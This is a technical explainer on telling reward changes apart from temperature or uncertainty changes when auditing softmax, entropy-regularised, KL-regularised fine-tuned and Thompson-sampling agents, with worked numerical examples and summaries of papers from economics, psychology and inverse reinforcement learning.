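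*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) gives the general condition for inferring the weights of a reward's parts from choices between pairs of options. The choices identify each part's weight divided by the temperature if the differences between the options span all the parts. Three arms that give only food fail this condition. An auditor should therefore look for choices in which the agent must trade one part of its reward against another, and treat an unchanged ratio among similar options as weak evidence about the rest of the reward.

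Even with suitable choices, the way a model fixes the scale can make its results misleading. *The Missing Coefficients* requires the weights to sum to one, which makes the temperature unique. In *Impaired adaptation of learning to contingency volatility in internalizing psychopathology*, Gagne, Zika and colleagues (2020) modelled people choosing between two shapes, who had to weigh the probability of a reward or an electric shock against its size. The two weights in their model also summed to one. If a participant came to care more about size and no less about probability, fitting such a model would give a smaller weight on probability and a lower temperature, although neither had changed in the participant. The relative weights would be correct, so an auditor should rely on those.

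Comparisons between agents have the same weakness. If one agent picks A 63 percent of the time and another picks it 88 percent, the second doesn't necessarily value A more than the first does. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that a highly rational agent playing for low stakes behaves like a highly irrational one playing for high stakes. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* deals with this by setting the value of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. This determines each agent's temperature, but comparing two agents' temperatures then assumes that both care equally about the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Only outside information, such as a choice whose stakes the auditor already knows, could justify that assumption.

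### The scale problem in economics

Economists who study choices between products or travel routes have long faced the same problem. Their standard model, the logit, is equivalent to softmax. It gives each option a utility, a weighted sum of attributes such as time and cost, and multiplies all utilities by a number called the scale. A large scale corresponds to a low temperature. A person's scale is small when influences outside the model, which look random to the economist, strongly affect their choices.

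The choice probabilities depend only on the product of the scale and the weights. If one group of travellers has estimated weights half as large as another's, its members may care half as much about time and money, or unmodelled influences may affect them twice as strongly. Davis, Burton and Kragt use two choice experiments in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis* to show that the reported weights vary with arbitrary decisions about how to fix the scale, and they give examples of papers that misinterpret the weights. The scale cancels in the ratio of two weights, so the weight on time divided by the weight on cost is still the money a traveller would pay to save an hour.

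Economists disagreed over whether scale and tastes can be separated when both vary randomly from person to person. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) introduced a model with both kinds of variation and compared it with simpler ones on ten data sets. Other researchers interpreted such models as measuring the two separately. Hess and Rose (2012) argued in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this was impossible, and that the models fitted better only because they allowed the weights to follow more flexible distributions.

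Hess and Rose illustrated this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, each between two routes that differed in time and cost. Letting only the scale vary between people improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 1,121 units over a model in which everyone was the same. It also cut the estimated value of an hour's travel time from about 38 kroner to about 9, so the better fit did not mean that the estimates were more believable. When Hess and Rose also let the weights vary, following a normal distribution, a random scale still improved the fit by 307 units. They then switched to lognormal distributions. Multiplying two lognormal variables gives another lognormal variable, so the random scale no longer made the model more flexible, and the improvement fell to 3 units.

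This is convincing evidence that the 307 units did not measure differences in scale. It doesn't show that the travellers had the same scale, and Hess and Rose don't claim that they did. Hess and Train (2017) explain in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that differences in scale make the weights rise and fall together, because people with a large scale have large weights on everything. Tastes can have the same effect. For example, appliance buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. Researchers can estimate the total correlation from the data, but not how much of it comes from each source.

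Hess and Rose recommend explaining differences in scale by something measurable, and cite Swait and Louviere (1993) as an example. An auditor could use a record of the temperature for this. An auditor with a long record of one agent can also calculate that agent's ratio of log-odds directly, whereas Hess and Rose had to infer differences between people from the distribution of choices across the whole group, because the Danish travellers made at most eight choices each. An auditor who pools short records from many agents has the same difficulty.

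### Reward sensitivity in models of learning

Psychologists run into the problem when they fit learning models to people's choices. These models usually use the inverse temperature, β = 1/τ, and some also include a reward sensitivity, ρ, which is how much a unit of payoff is worth to the person. The person's value estimate moves towards ρ times the payoff. If the estimate starts at zero, it is always proportional to ρ, so the log-odds depend on β and ρ only through their product, βρ.

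van Maanen and Miletić (2020), in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, conclude that researchers must hold one of the two constant to estimate the other. (They write the quantity that the data identify as a ratio, but their own learning rule makes it the product.) The learning rate doesn't have this problem, because it determines how quickly choices respond to payoffs. A researcher who finds that β varies with some trait, having assumed that ρ is 1 for everyone, could have attributed the same finding to ρ by fixing β instead.

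Researchers make this decision in different ways. *Sample size matters when estimating test–retest reliability of behaviour* fits the same choices with two families of models, one with an inverse temperature and the other with a reward sensitivity. *Associability-modulated loss learning is increased in posttraumatic stress disorder* first estimates the inverse temperature without a reward sensitivity, then fixes the temperature at the group average while estimating the sensitivity. Under that procedure, a participant who simply chose more randomly than average would appear to care less about the outcomes.

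The choice affects how to read a well-known result about depression. In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) analysed 392 sessions in which people judged whether a briefly shown mouth was long or short. A correct answer earned a reward 75 percent of the time for one length and 30 percent for the other, so people learned to favour the more often rewarded answer when in doubt. Huys and colleagues wanted to know whether people with anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, valued the rewards less or learned from them more slowly. They found that anhedonia was associated with lower reward sensitivity but not with a lower learning rate.

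However, their softmax rule has no temperature, so greater randomness in choice would also reduce the estimated sensitivity. The model's separate weight for following the instructions could help distinguish the two explanations. A higher temperature would shrink this weight and the reward sensitivity in the same proportion, while a loss of interest in the rewards would shrink only the sensitivity. The group comparisons in the paper did not use this form of the ratio check. They tested differences in sensitivity against differences in learning rate and assumed that all other parameters had the same distribution in each group. The evidence for any group difference was also modest, with Bayes factors of at most 3 over a model with no group difference.

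### Several rewards and several temperatures

An auditor may have many trajectories, or records of successive situations and actions, without knowing which agents share a reward or a temperature. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) presents a method for sorting these trajectories. It assumes that each one was produced by one of K rewards combined with one of H temperatures. The method estimates the rewards, the temperatures and how common each combination is, and gives the probability that a trajectory came from each combination.

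Zhu, Fang and Zheng prove that the distribution of sufficiently long trajectories determines all of these quantities uniquely, apart from the order of the labels. The theorem requires that

- the observer knows how actions lead from state to state, how much the agents discount the future, and which features the rewards depend on,
- an agent can get from every state to every other,
- the rewards all differ, the temperatures all differ, and every combination occurs,
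- each reward averages zero over the actions in every state, which rules out potential shaping, and has a fixed overall size of one.

Fixing the size of the rewards makes the temperature identifiable, but only by convention. Applying the method's rules for centring and sizing rewards to the three-armed example, with equal weight on each arm, gives a temperature of 1.22 when tau is 0.5 and 0.49 when tau is 0.2. The temperature is also 0.49 if tau stays at 0.5 and the rewards are multiplied by 2.5. The method therefore treats every difference in overall scale as a difference in temperature.

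The same convention explains another of their results, that a model with K × H rewards and one common temperature cannot reproduce the behaviour of K rewards crossed with H temperatures. It could if the rewards were free to differ in size. The method detects whether groups of agents share the same relative rewards but follow them with different consistency. An auditor can still use this, because a difference in relative rewards means the reward has changed, whereas a difference in consistency alone may not.

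In simulations that fitted the model's assumptions, on a grid of 80 cells with nine actions, the method worked well when the trajectories were long. With ten actions per trajectory, adding more trajectories improved the estimated rewards but barely helped to classify individual trajectories, whereas longer trajectories improved both. With 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions each, the method found the correct numbers of rewards and temperatures in 90 to 100 percent of 50 runs, depending on the setting. It also predicted new trajectories better than a model with the same number of groups but a single temperature. The typical advantage was small, at most about 0.002 in log-likelihood per action, but over 1,000 actions that makes the likelihood about nine times as high.

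Zhu, Fang and Zheng then applied the method to 140 autumn journeys by 79 white storks. The best model had four rewards and three temperatures (0.54, 0.80 and 1.05). Young birds more often followed a reward that favoured flying southwest, while older birds more often followed one that favoured staying in the north. Within a reward group, birds with higher temperatures generally took less direct routes.

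Within this model, the evidence for more than one temperature is strong. The best model with a single temperature scored 179 points worse on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. The number of rewards is much less certain, since a model with three rewards and three temperatures scored less than 2 points worse than the best model. The theorem offers little support here, because it guarantees a unique answer only for trajectories of at least 2KH × (number of states) − 1 actions. That is 639 actions for two rewards and two temperatures on the simulated grid. The stork map has 7,893 cells, so the guarantee would require about 189,000 daily moves per journey, and the average journey had 74. Shorter trajectories may be enough, since the bound is sufficient but not necessary, but this can't be checked directly because nobody knows the storks' true rewards.

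The method also assumes that the reward and temperature stay fixed throughout each trajectory. To check whether one agent has changed, an auditor would have to split its record at the suspected date and treat the two parts as separate trajectories. If both parts fell into the same reward group at different temperatures, the auditor could conclude that the agent's relative rewards had probably not changed, at least among the features in the model. Splitting the record in the wrong place would mix old and new behaviour in one part, which could look like a higher temperature.

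## Entropy-regularised policies: when less exploration reverses a preference

An entropy-regularised agent maximises its reward plus tau times the randomness of its own choices, both now and later. Entropy measures this randomness:

H = −[sum of p(a) log p(a) over all actions a].

A policy's entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action and ln K if it picks evenly among K actions. In a bandit, an entropy-regularised agent follows softmax with tau, the weight on entropy, as the temperature. This is because every pull leads back to the same situation, so no arm gives access to more randomness than another. In a task with several steps, some actions leave more options open than others, and the agent values those actions more highly by an amount that depends on tau.

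### The soft Bellman equations

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch set out the equations for such an agent in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. V(s) is the value of being in state s, Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there, and γ is the discount factor:

V(s) = τ log [sum of exp(Q(s, a)/τ) over all actions a]

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [average of V(s′) over the next states s′]

p(a in s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ).

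The last line is the softmax rule again, but applied to different values. Under ordinary softmax, an action's value is its expected reward, and τ only sets how sharply choices respond to that value. Here Q includes the value of the next state, which depends on τ. V(s) is always higher than the best Q in that state, by at most τ ln K, a bound reached when all K actions are equally good. As τ approaches zero, this gap disappears and the agent values each state by its best action alone.

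### A preference that flips with tau

Suppose an agent can go left (L), which pays 1 and ends the task, or right (R), which pays nothing at first but leads to two options worth 0.8 each. There is no discounting. After going right, the agent picks evenly between the two options, so it values R at

τ log(2 exp(0.8/τ)) = 0.8 + τ ln 2.

When the temperature τ is 0.5, R is worth 1.147 and the agent picks it with probability 0.573. When τ is 0.1, R is worth 0.869 and the probability is 0.213. The agent's most likely action switches from R to L as τ falls below 0.2/ln 2 = 0.289, although the reward never changed and the agent had nothing left to learn. A softmax agent that used ordinary values would pick R with probability 0.401 at τ = 0.5 and 0.119 at τ = 0.1, and L would be its most likely action at every temperature.

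The flip can happen at a much lower τ in longer tasks. If R led to ten two-way choices in a row, with the same total reward of 0.8 whatever the agent did, the premium would be 10τ ln 2 and the flip would happen at τ = 0.029.

The ratio of log-odds, a reliable check for softmax, also fails here. Suppose the agent has a third action, M, which gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the task. The log-odds of L against R are 0.2/τ − ln 2, and those of L against M are 0.5/τ. Their ratio is about 0.4 − 1.39τ, so it rises from −0.29 to 0.26 as τ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. An auditor who assumed softmax would conclude that the agent's reward had changed. For entropy-regularised agents, neither the modal action nor the log-odds ratio in a single state is a reliable test for a change of reward.

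The choices after R provide some of the missing information. The table uses the two-action version again and starts from tau = 0.1.

| What changes | Probability of R | Split between the options after R |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (τ = 0.1) | 0.213 | 50–50 |
| τ rises to 0.5 | 0.573 | 50–50 |
| One option behind R rises from 0.8 to 1.02 | 0.573 | 90–10 |
| Both options rise from 0.8 to 0.96 | 0.573 | 50–50 |

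An auditor who saw only the first choice couldn't tell the last three rows apart. The second choice distinguishes the third row, which is a real reward change, because going right for the improved option is now better than going left. The fourth row still looks exactly like a rise in tau, but it isn't a reward change in the relevant sense. L still has a higher reward than R, and the gap has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.04, which is the same as dividing all the rewards by five and adding a constant.

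This agent never picks R more than two thirds of the time, however high τ is, because two of the three routes through the task begin with R. If it picked R 75 percent of the time and then split evenly between the two options that follow, both options would have to be worth more than 1. When outcomes are deterministic and there is no discounting, the probability of a complete route is proportional to exp(total reward/τ). The auditor can then apply the softmax checks to whole routes, and L is the most likely route at every τ. This shortcut doesn't generally work when outcomes are random or the agent discounts future rewards.

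The reversal also depends on how the agent uses entropy. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes agents that include entropy in their objective from those that use it only to regularise policy updates. The first kind seeks out states where it can act randomly and still earn a high return. An auditor therefore can't tell whether to expect reversals just from seeing an entropy term in the training code.

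### Reversals in trained agents

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, built a similar example with a continuous range of actions from −1 to 1. Any action in the lower half leads to a good state, where actions between −0.1 and 0.1 earn 1 and all others earn −20. Any action in the upper half leads to a bad state, where every action earns −1. With the entropy weight at 1, soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used entropy-regularised algorithm, settled in the middle of the upper half. PPO, their comparison without entropy maximisation, chose the lower half. The agent must act precisely to do well in the good state, whereas acting randomly in the bad state doesn't reduce its reward. The soft Bellman equations therefore give the good state a value of about −0.6 and the bad state about −0.3. With the entropy weight at 0.5, the good state has the higher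 value, so here too less exploration would reverse the preference.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that any task with continuous actions can be modified to produce this effect. Inserting extra states after a chosen state can make the entropy-regularised agent follow any distribution of actions in that state, while the policy that maximises reward alone stays the same. The proof doesn't show how often reversals occur in ordinary tasks.

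In their simulations, SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, and better in three other tasks. The two algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy, so this comparison is little evidence of the cause. In a more convincing test, the researchers trained an extra network on SAC's data to estimate values without the entropy term. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC's values were higher for steering further away, while the plain values were higher for steering back. When the researchers let SAC use the plain values wherever the two sets of values differed greatly, it mostly corrected its behaviour in the vehicle and quadrotor tasks.

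An auditor with access to the agent's training could make the same comparison. A change in tau can reverse the mode in the states where soft and plain values favour different actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method scales poorly because it requires good value estimates across the whole range of actions.

### Which rewards explain a policy

Cao and colleagues' first theorem describes every reward that could explain an entropy-regularised agent's behaviour. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. For a given tau and discount factor, there is exactly one reward for which that policy is optimal and v is the value function:

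r(s, a) = τ log p(a in s) + v(s) − γ × [average of v(s′) over the next states s′].

Counting the unknowns shows why v is free. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state add up to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s). If tau is also unknown, n + 1 numbers are missing, as Zhu and colleagues note.

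A reward at a fixed temperature can therefore account for any policy of this kind, so an agent's choices can't prove that tau has changed. If the agent in the example starts to pick R 57.3 percent of the time, an auditor who insists that tau is still 0.1 can find a reward that fits. One such reward gives 1 for L and 0.96 for either option after R. Another also gives 1 for L, but splits the 0.96 into 0.5 for going right and 0.46 for either option.

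This is less of a problem for the auditor than it seems. The rewards the theorem allows at a given tau differ only by potential shaping, which doesn't affect how they rank policies. As with softmax, assuming a different tau only rescales the set. So if only tau has changed, every reward that explains the new behaviour at the old tau is a rescaled and reshaped version of the original, which doesn't count as a reward change. Entropy-regularised policies therefore pass the separability test, although checking a single state won't show this.

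The check that works uses the whole policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy determines the reward divided by tau, once shaping has made the reward average zero over the actions in every state. An auditor can compute this quantity for two periods from the logarithms of the choice probabilities. If one period's values are a positive multiple of the other's, a change in tau is enough to explain the difference, and if they are not, the reward has changed.

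This needs far more information than the softmax check. The auditor must know the discount factor, where each action leads, and how the agent chooses in every state, and must assume that the agent plans optimally and uses the same tau throughout.

### Observing the same reward in two settings

Shaping matters when the auditor wants to predict behaviour in a new environment. In the example, the agent may receive its 0.8 immediately on going right or only after choosing one of the two options. Without discounting, it makes the same choices in both cases. Its choices differ if the task stops with probability one half after the first step, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.5. With tau at 0.1, the agent then picks R about 16 percent of the time if it gets the 0.8 immediately, but only about 0.4 percent of the time if it gets it later.

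Cao and colleagues propose a remedy based on this idea. If an observer sees optimal policies for the same reward under two discount factors or two sets of transition probabilities, the formula above must give the same r(s, a) in both settings. This provides nk equations for the 2n unknown values. If the settings differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant.

Rolland and colleagues give a condition for checking whether two settings differ enough: a matrix built from the settings' transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1. If only the discount factor varies, the actions must differ sufficiently in where they lead. The method always fails if the state includes something that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. If an agent gets extra reward on rainy days whatever it does, its choices will never reveal this, however many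 settings the observer tries. This failure is harmless for an auditor, because such a bonus doesn't affect how the reward ranks policies. Cao and colleagues raise a more practical worry. If two settings differ only slightly, the equations can be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

The remedy also assumes that the reward is the same in both settings, but whether the reward has changed is what the auditor is trying to find out. Suppose the auditor watches the original task in January. In March, the auditor watches the version that may stop early, and the agent picks R 16 percent of the time. If the reward hasn't changed, the agent must be getting its 0.8 immediately. But an agent that has to wait would also pick R 16 percent of the time if its payoff had since doubled to 1.6. The auditor would then miss a reward change that made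 R better than L and would also misjudge when the reward arrives.

Sometimes no single reward fits both sets of observations, which is a sign that something changed between them. How often this happens depends on the number of actions. The changes that are still consistent with a single reward form a space of 2n − 1 dimensions, out of nk for all possible changes. With two actions per state, that is all but one of the dimensions, so nearly any change can go unnoticed. With ten actions, most changes would leave the equations without a solution. A change in tau can also leave them without a solution, since the theorem assumes that tau is known and equal in both settings. It would be safer to observe both settings within a short period, before the reward is likely to have changed, and to repeat the pair of observations later.

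### Limited data and changing rewards

The theorems so far assume that the observer knows the policy exactly. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, bound the error when the observer has only N recorded actions. Their method estimates the policy by maximum likelihood and multiplies the log-probabilities by tau. It then chooses the reward with the smallest average square from the set that Cao and colleagues describe, weighting the average by how often the agent visits each state and takes each action. This gives the observer a single reward to estimate, but it doesn't identify which of the possible rewards is the true one.

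The squared error falls roughly as 1/N for simple classes of policy, but more slowly when the state is continuous and the policy can be any smooth function of it. For one common degree of smoothness, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data with two state variables and 1,000 times as much with eight. Belomestny and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on N, apart from logarithmic factors, so a better algorithm can't avoid this slower rate in general.

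The method assumes that tau is known, but a wrong value would only rescale the estimated reward. The weighting is a bigger problem because it depends on the agent's behaviour. A change in tau therefore also changes the weights, and the method may then choose a differently shaped reward. An auditor comparing two periods should use the same weights for both, as Zhu and colleagues' method does.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) allows the reward to change while the agent is acting. It starts from the version of Cao and colleagues' theorem for tasks of fixed length, where a different reward at every time step could explain almost any behaviour. The paper narrows the possibilities in two ways. One is to find the explanation with the fewest reward switches by working backwards from the end of the task and extending each stretch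 of constant reward as far as it will go. The other is to assume that the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few shared features, such as being at home or near water, without specifying the features in advance.

In a test of the first approach on a grid of 25 cells, with 50 time steps and five switches in the reward, the algorithm found all five switches when given the exact policy. When it had to estimate the policy from recorded runs, it needed 8 million runs to match this result. On average, it found 3.5 switches with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. It never reported more switches than there were.

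Shehab and colleagues fix tau at 1 throughout. If an agent's tau fell from 1 to 0.5 halfway through a task, their algorithm could fit the sharper choices only with larger rewards, and would probably report a switch. An auditor would need to check whether the rewards before and after the switch differ in more than scale and shaping. The data requirement is a greater obstacle. Shehab and colleagues estimate a separate policy for each time step by pooling many runs in which the reward changes at the same moments, and one long record of a single agent doesn't provide such runs.

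### Fine-tuned language models

Developers who fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning often use a related objective. They maximise reward minus tau times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the model before this training. *EXACT* (2026) derives the optimum, crediting the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023):

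p(answer) = p_ref(answer) × exp(reward/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards based on human preferences and for rewards based on automatic checks of correctness. It also notes that many training algorithms only approximate this objective, so a real model may not match the formula exactly.

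*Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) points out that, in tasks of fixed length, the objective with a uniform reference differs from the entropy-regularised one only by a constant. The difference matters in tasks that can end early, because the agent no longer earns anything for making an extra random choice. In the example with L and R, it would therefore value R at 0.8 for every tau. But a reference model can cause other reversals, because tau determines how far the reward can move the policy away from the reference model.

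Suppose a model can give three one-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word), with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and rewards of 1, 1.2 and 0. When tau is 0.5, the first answer is the most likely because the reference model favours it, but lowering tau to 0.1 makes the second the most likely because it has the highest reward. An auditor who has the reference model can remove its influence by dividing each answer's probability by its reference probability. The difference between the logarithms of any two answers' quotients is exactly their reward difference divided by tau, so the ratio check for softmax works on these quotients.

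The auditor must use the right reference, though. Some developers train in several rounds and reset the reference to the current model after each one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k such rounds with the same reward are equivalent to a single round with tau divided by k. An auditor who compares the final model with the original reference will therefore infer a lower tau or a larger reward, although neither changed between rounds. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the score the model was trained to maximise, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets.

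### The sampling temperature

Users of a language model can also set a sampling temperature when they generate text. It divides the logarithms of the next-token probabilities after training, and is different from the tau in the training objective. For the model with three answers, the two have opposite effects.

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
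| Trained with τ = 0.5, sampled at 1 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Trained with τ = 0.1, sampled at 1 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Trained with τ = 0.5, sampled at 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

The last two rows each divide a temperature by five. Lowering tau strengthens only the reward's influence, so the second answer becomes more likely than the first. Lowering the sampling temperature strengthens all of the trained model's existing preferences, including those inherited from the reference, so the first answer's lead grows. An auditor should therefore compare models at the same sampling temperature, preferably 1, before dividing by the reference probabilities.

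The tau in the objective can be adjusted after training. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) proves that models trained with different values of tau are all geometric mixtures of the reference model and any one of the trained models, and uses this to approximate a different tau during text generation, without retraining. A developer could use this method to change a model's most likely answer without changing its weights or reward.

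When an answer has more than one token, the sampling temperature rescales the probabilities of each next token as in ordinary softmax, so it never changes which token is most likely given the tokens so far. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), this temperature does not account for how a token affects the likelihood of later ones.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, compare this with sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. In a version of their example, one answer begins with the token a and two begin with b, with probabilities in the ratio 8 to 5 to 5, so the first token is more likely to be b, by 10 to 8. A sampling temperature of 0.5 squares these two numbers, and b is still more likely, by 100 to 64. Squaring the probabilities of the whole answers instead gives 64 for a and 25 + 25 = 50 for b, so a becomes the more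 likely first token. An entropy-regularised agent would make the same switch if its reward for each answer were the logarithm of the original probability and tau fell from 1 to 0.5. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the two methods differ at each token by a factor that reflects how likely the possible continuations are. This factor corresponds to the next state's value in the soft Bellman equations. The two methods agree on the last token because nothing follows it.

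## Thompson sampling: exploration set by the agent's own uncertainty

How much a softmax agent explores depends on a temperature that somebody has to set. A Thompson sampling agent doesn't need such a number, because its exploration comes from its own uncertainty about the arms. For each arm it keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the arm's true value given the payoffs so far. In every round it takes three steps:

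1. Draw one value at random from each arm's posterior.
2. Pull the arm with the highest draw.
3. Update that arm's posterior with the payoff.

Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for clinical trials. Researchers largely ignored it until about 2010, but it is now widely used. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives product recommendation as one of many applications.

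Suppose an agent initially estimates that arm A is worth 0.5 and arm B is worth 0, with a Gaussian posterior of variance 1 for each. It assumes that payoffs vary around an arm's value with variance 1. If it draws 0.2 from A's posterior and 0.9 from B's, it pulls B, although its estimate for B is lower. Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings (2024), in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private*, analyse an agent with the same two variances. After n pulls of an arm, that agent's posterior variance is 1/(n + 1), and its estimate is the average of the arm's payoffs, with the starting estimate counted as one extra payoff. A payoff of −0.4 from B would therefore lower B's estimate to −0.2 and its variance to 0.5.

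### Posterior width as a temperature

The difference between two independent Gaussian draws is also Gaussian. Its mean is the gap between the two estimates, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The agent picks A when this difference is above zero, which happens with probability

P(A) = Φ(gap / √(var A + var B)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x.

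At the start, the agent picks A with probability Φ(0.5/√2) = Φ(0.354) = 0.638. After 24 pulls of each arm, both variances have fallen to 0.04. If the estimated gap is still 0.5, the agent picks A with probability Φ(0.5/0.283) = Φ(1.77) = 0.962. Its reward and estimated gap are the same as before, but it explores much less because its estimates are more certain.

The denominator plays the same role as the temperature in softmax, a comparison that *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* also makes. Psychologists use this dependence on total uncertainty to test whether people choose by Thompson sampling. An auditor who treats the denominator as constant will conclude that the gap has grown by a factor of 5, or by a factor of 5.7 if they fit softmax with a constant temperature.

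An auditor can calculate the posterior widths, though, unlike a softmax temperature. In this model they depend on the prior, the noise variance and the number of pulls, but not on the payoffs. The auditor should use the actual number of pulls for each arm, because a Thompson sampler soon pulls the better one more often. After 99 pulls of A and 9 of B, the variances are 0.01 and 0.1, and a gap of 0.5 gives a 0.934 probability of choosing A. Nearly all the remaining exploration comes from uncertainty about B.

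### When the best-looking arm is not the most likely choice

With two arms, the one with the higher estimate is always the more likely choice. Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* that this is not always true with three or more. Suppose an agent has pulled A so often that it is practically certain A is worth 0.1, and it estimates B and C at 0, each with a variance of 1. It picks A only if its draws for B and C both fall below 0.1, which happens with probability 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29. B and C each have a probability of 0.35, so A is the least likely choice despite having the highest estimate.

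If the agent then pulls B and C 99 times each and its estimates stay the same, A's probability rises to 0.71 and B's and C's fall to 0.15 each. An auditor who assumed equal and constant widths would conclude that the rewards had changed and A had gone from worst to best, when only the agent's uncertainty had changed. The mistake is easy to make if the auditor starts watching halfway through and doesn't know how often the agent had already pulled each arm.

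If the auditor does know the widths, Thompson sampling passes the separability test. Some versions have an explicit exploration parameter. Wang and colleagues multiply all the posterior widths by a number, and Ou and colleagues study an agent that inflates the variance of its draws to protect privacy. Doubling all the widths affects choices in the same way as halving all the gaps, which is a rescaling and doesn't count as a reward change. For given widths, each set of choice probabilities fits only one set of gaps, so changing the multiplier can't imitate any other change in the values.

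### What choices reveal about the agent's assumptions

An auditor may have to infer the agent's prior and its noise variance from the agent's choices. *Identifiability of Gaussian Bayesian bandit models* (Speekenbrink, 2019) examines whether this is possible in principle for a learner that uses a Kalman filter, a common model of how people learn in bandit tasks. The filter tracks the mean and variance of each arm's value and allows the values to drift over time. Its four parameters are the prior mean, the prior variance, the noise variance and the drift variance.

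After each payoff, the filter moves the arm's estimate a fraction of the way towards that payoff. The fraction, known as the Kalman gain, is

gain = (posterior variance + drift variance) / (posterior variance + drift variance + noise variance).

Multiplying the prior, drift and noise variances by the same number leaves every gain unchanged, so the estimates are the same after any sequence of payoffs. Softmax choices depend only on the estimates, so even unlimited data can determine only the ratios of the variances, not their size. An upper confidence bound rule adds a multiple of each arm's standard deviation to its estimate. If the variances are four times as large, halving that multiple gives the same choices, so this model is not identifiable either.

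Plain Thompson sampling has no multiple to adjust. In the two-arm example, quadrupling the variances lowers the probability of choosing A from 0.638 to 0.570 at the start, and from 0.962 to 0.812 after 24 pulls of each arm. Speekenbrink concludes that all four parameters are identifiable under Thompson sampling. He shows briefly that the rescaling that makes parameters unidentifiable in the other two models doesn't do so here, but he doesn't separately rule out every other combination of parameters.

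The result also depends on knowing how much a payoff is worth to the agent. Speekenbrink's model feeds payoffs into the filter as they are, so 10 points count as 10. If the value of a point to the agent is unknown, as in the models with reward sensitivity, the ambiguity returns. Doubling that value and the prior mean while quadrupling the variances doubles every estimate and standard deviation, so the ratio inside Φ stays the same. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) finds the same limit in a more general model of choice with Gaussian utilities, where choices among three options determine the means only up to a positive factor t and the covariances only up to t². A free multiplier on the posterior widths, like the one in Wang and colleagues' model, also brings back the ambiguity.

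As with softmax, this matters mainly when an auditor compares agents. If one person chooses more evenly than another, the first may have started out less certain or may care less about the payoffs.

### Recovering the gaps the agent believes in

Since the widths follow from the pulls, an auditor can run the choice formula backwards. With two arms,

gap = √(var A + var B) × Φ⁻¹(P(A)),

so a probability of 0.962 after 24 pulls of each arm gives back the gap of 0.5.

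Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, develop this idea for any number of arms. Their observer sees which arms the agent pulls but not the payoffs, and tries to recover the gaps the agent believes in. These may differ from the true gaps, which are hard to recover because a good learner soon stops pulling bad arms. Exact Thompson probabilities have no simple inverse with many arms, so the paper uses a family of rules that approximate them:

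P(a) = F((m(a) − κ) / σ(a)).

Here m(a) and σ(a) are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's posterior for arm a, F is an increasing function such as Φ, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With independent priors, the observer calculates the widths from

σ(a)² = 1 / (1/prior variance + pulls of a/noise variance).

Solving the choice rule for m(a) and subtracting it from the same expression for a reference arm removes κ:

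gap = σ(ref) × F⁻¹(P(ref)) − σ(a) × F⁻¹(P(a)).

The reference is the arm the agent has pulled most often, since the observer can't know which arm is really best.

If the agent follows such a rule and the observer knows its probabilities, the formula recovers the gaps exactly. A true Thompson sampler has the same posterior but slightly different probabilities, so the formula introduces an error. With two arms of equal width and F = Φ, it gives 0.71 instead of 0.5, which is too large by a factor of √2. An auditor of two arms should therefore use the exact formula. The error matters less for comparisons over time, because the factor is constant while the two widths stay equal.

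#### Near-certain choices

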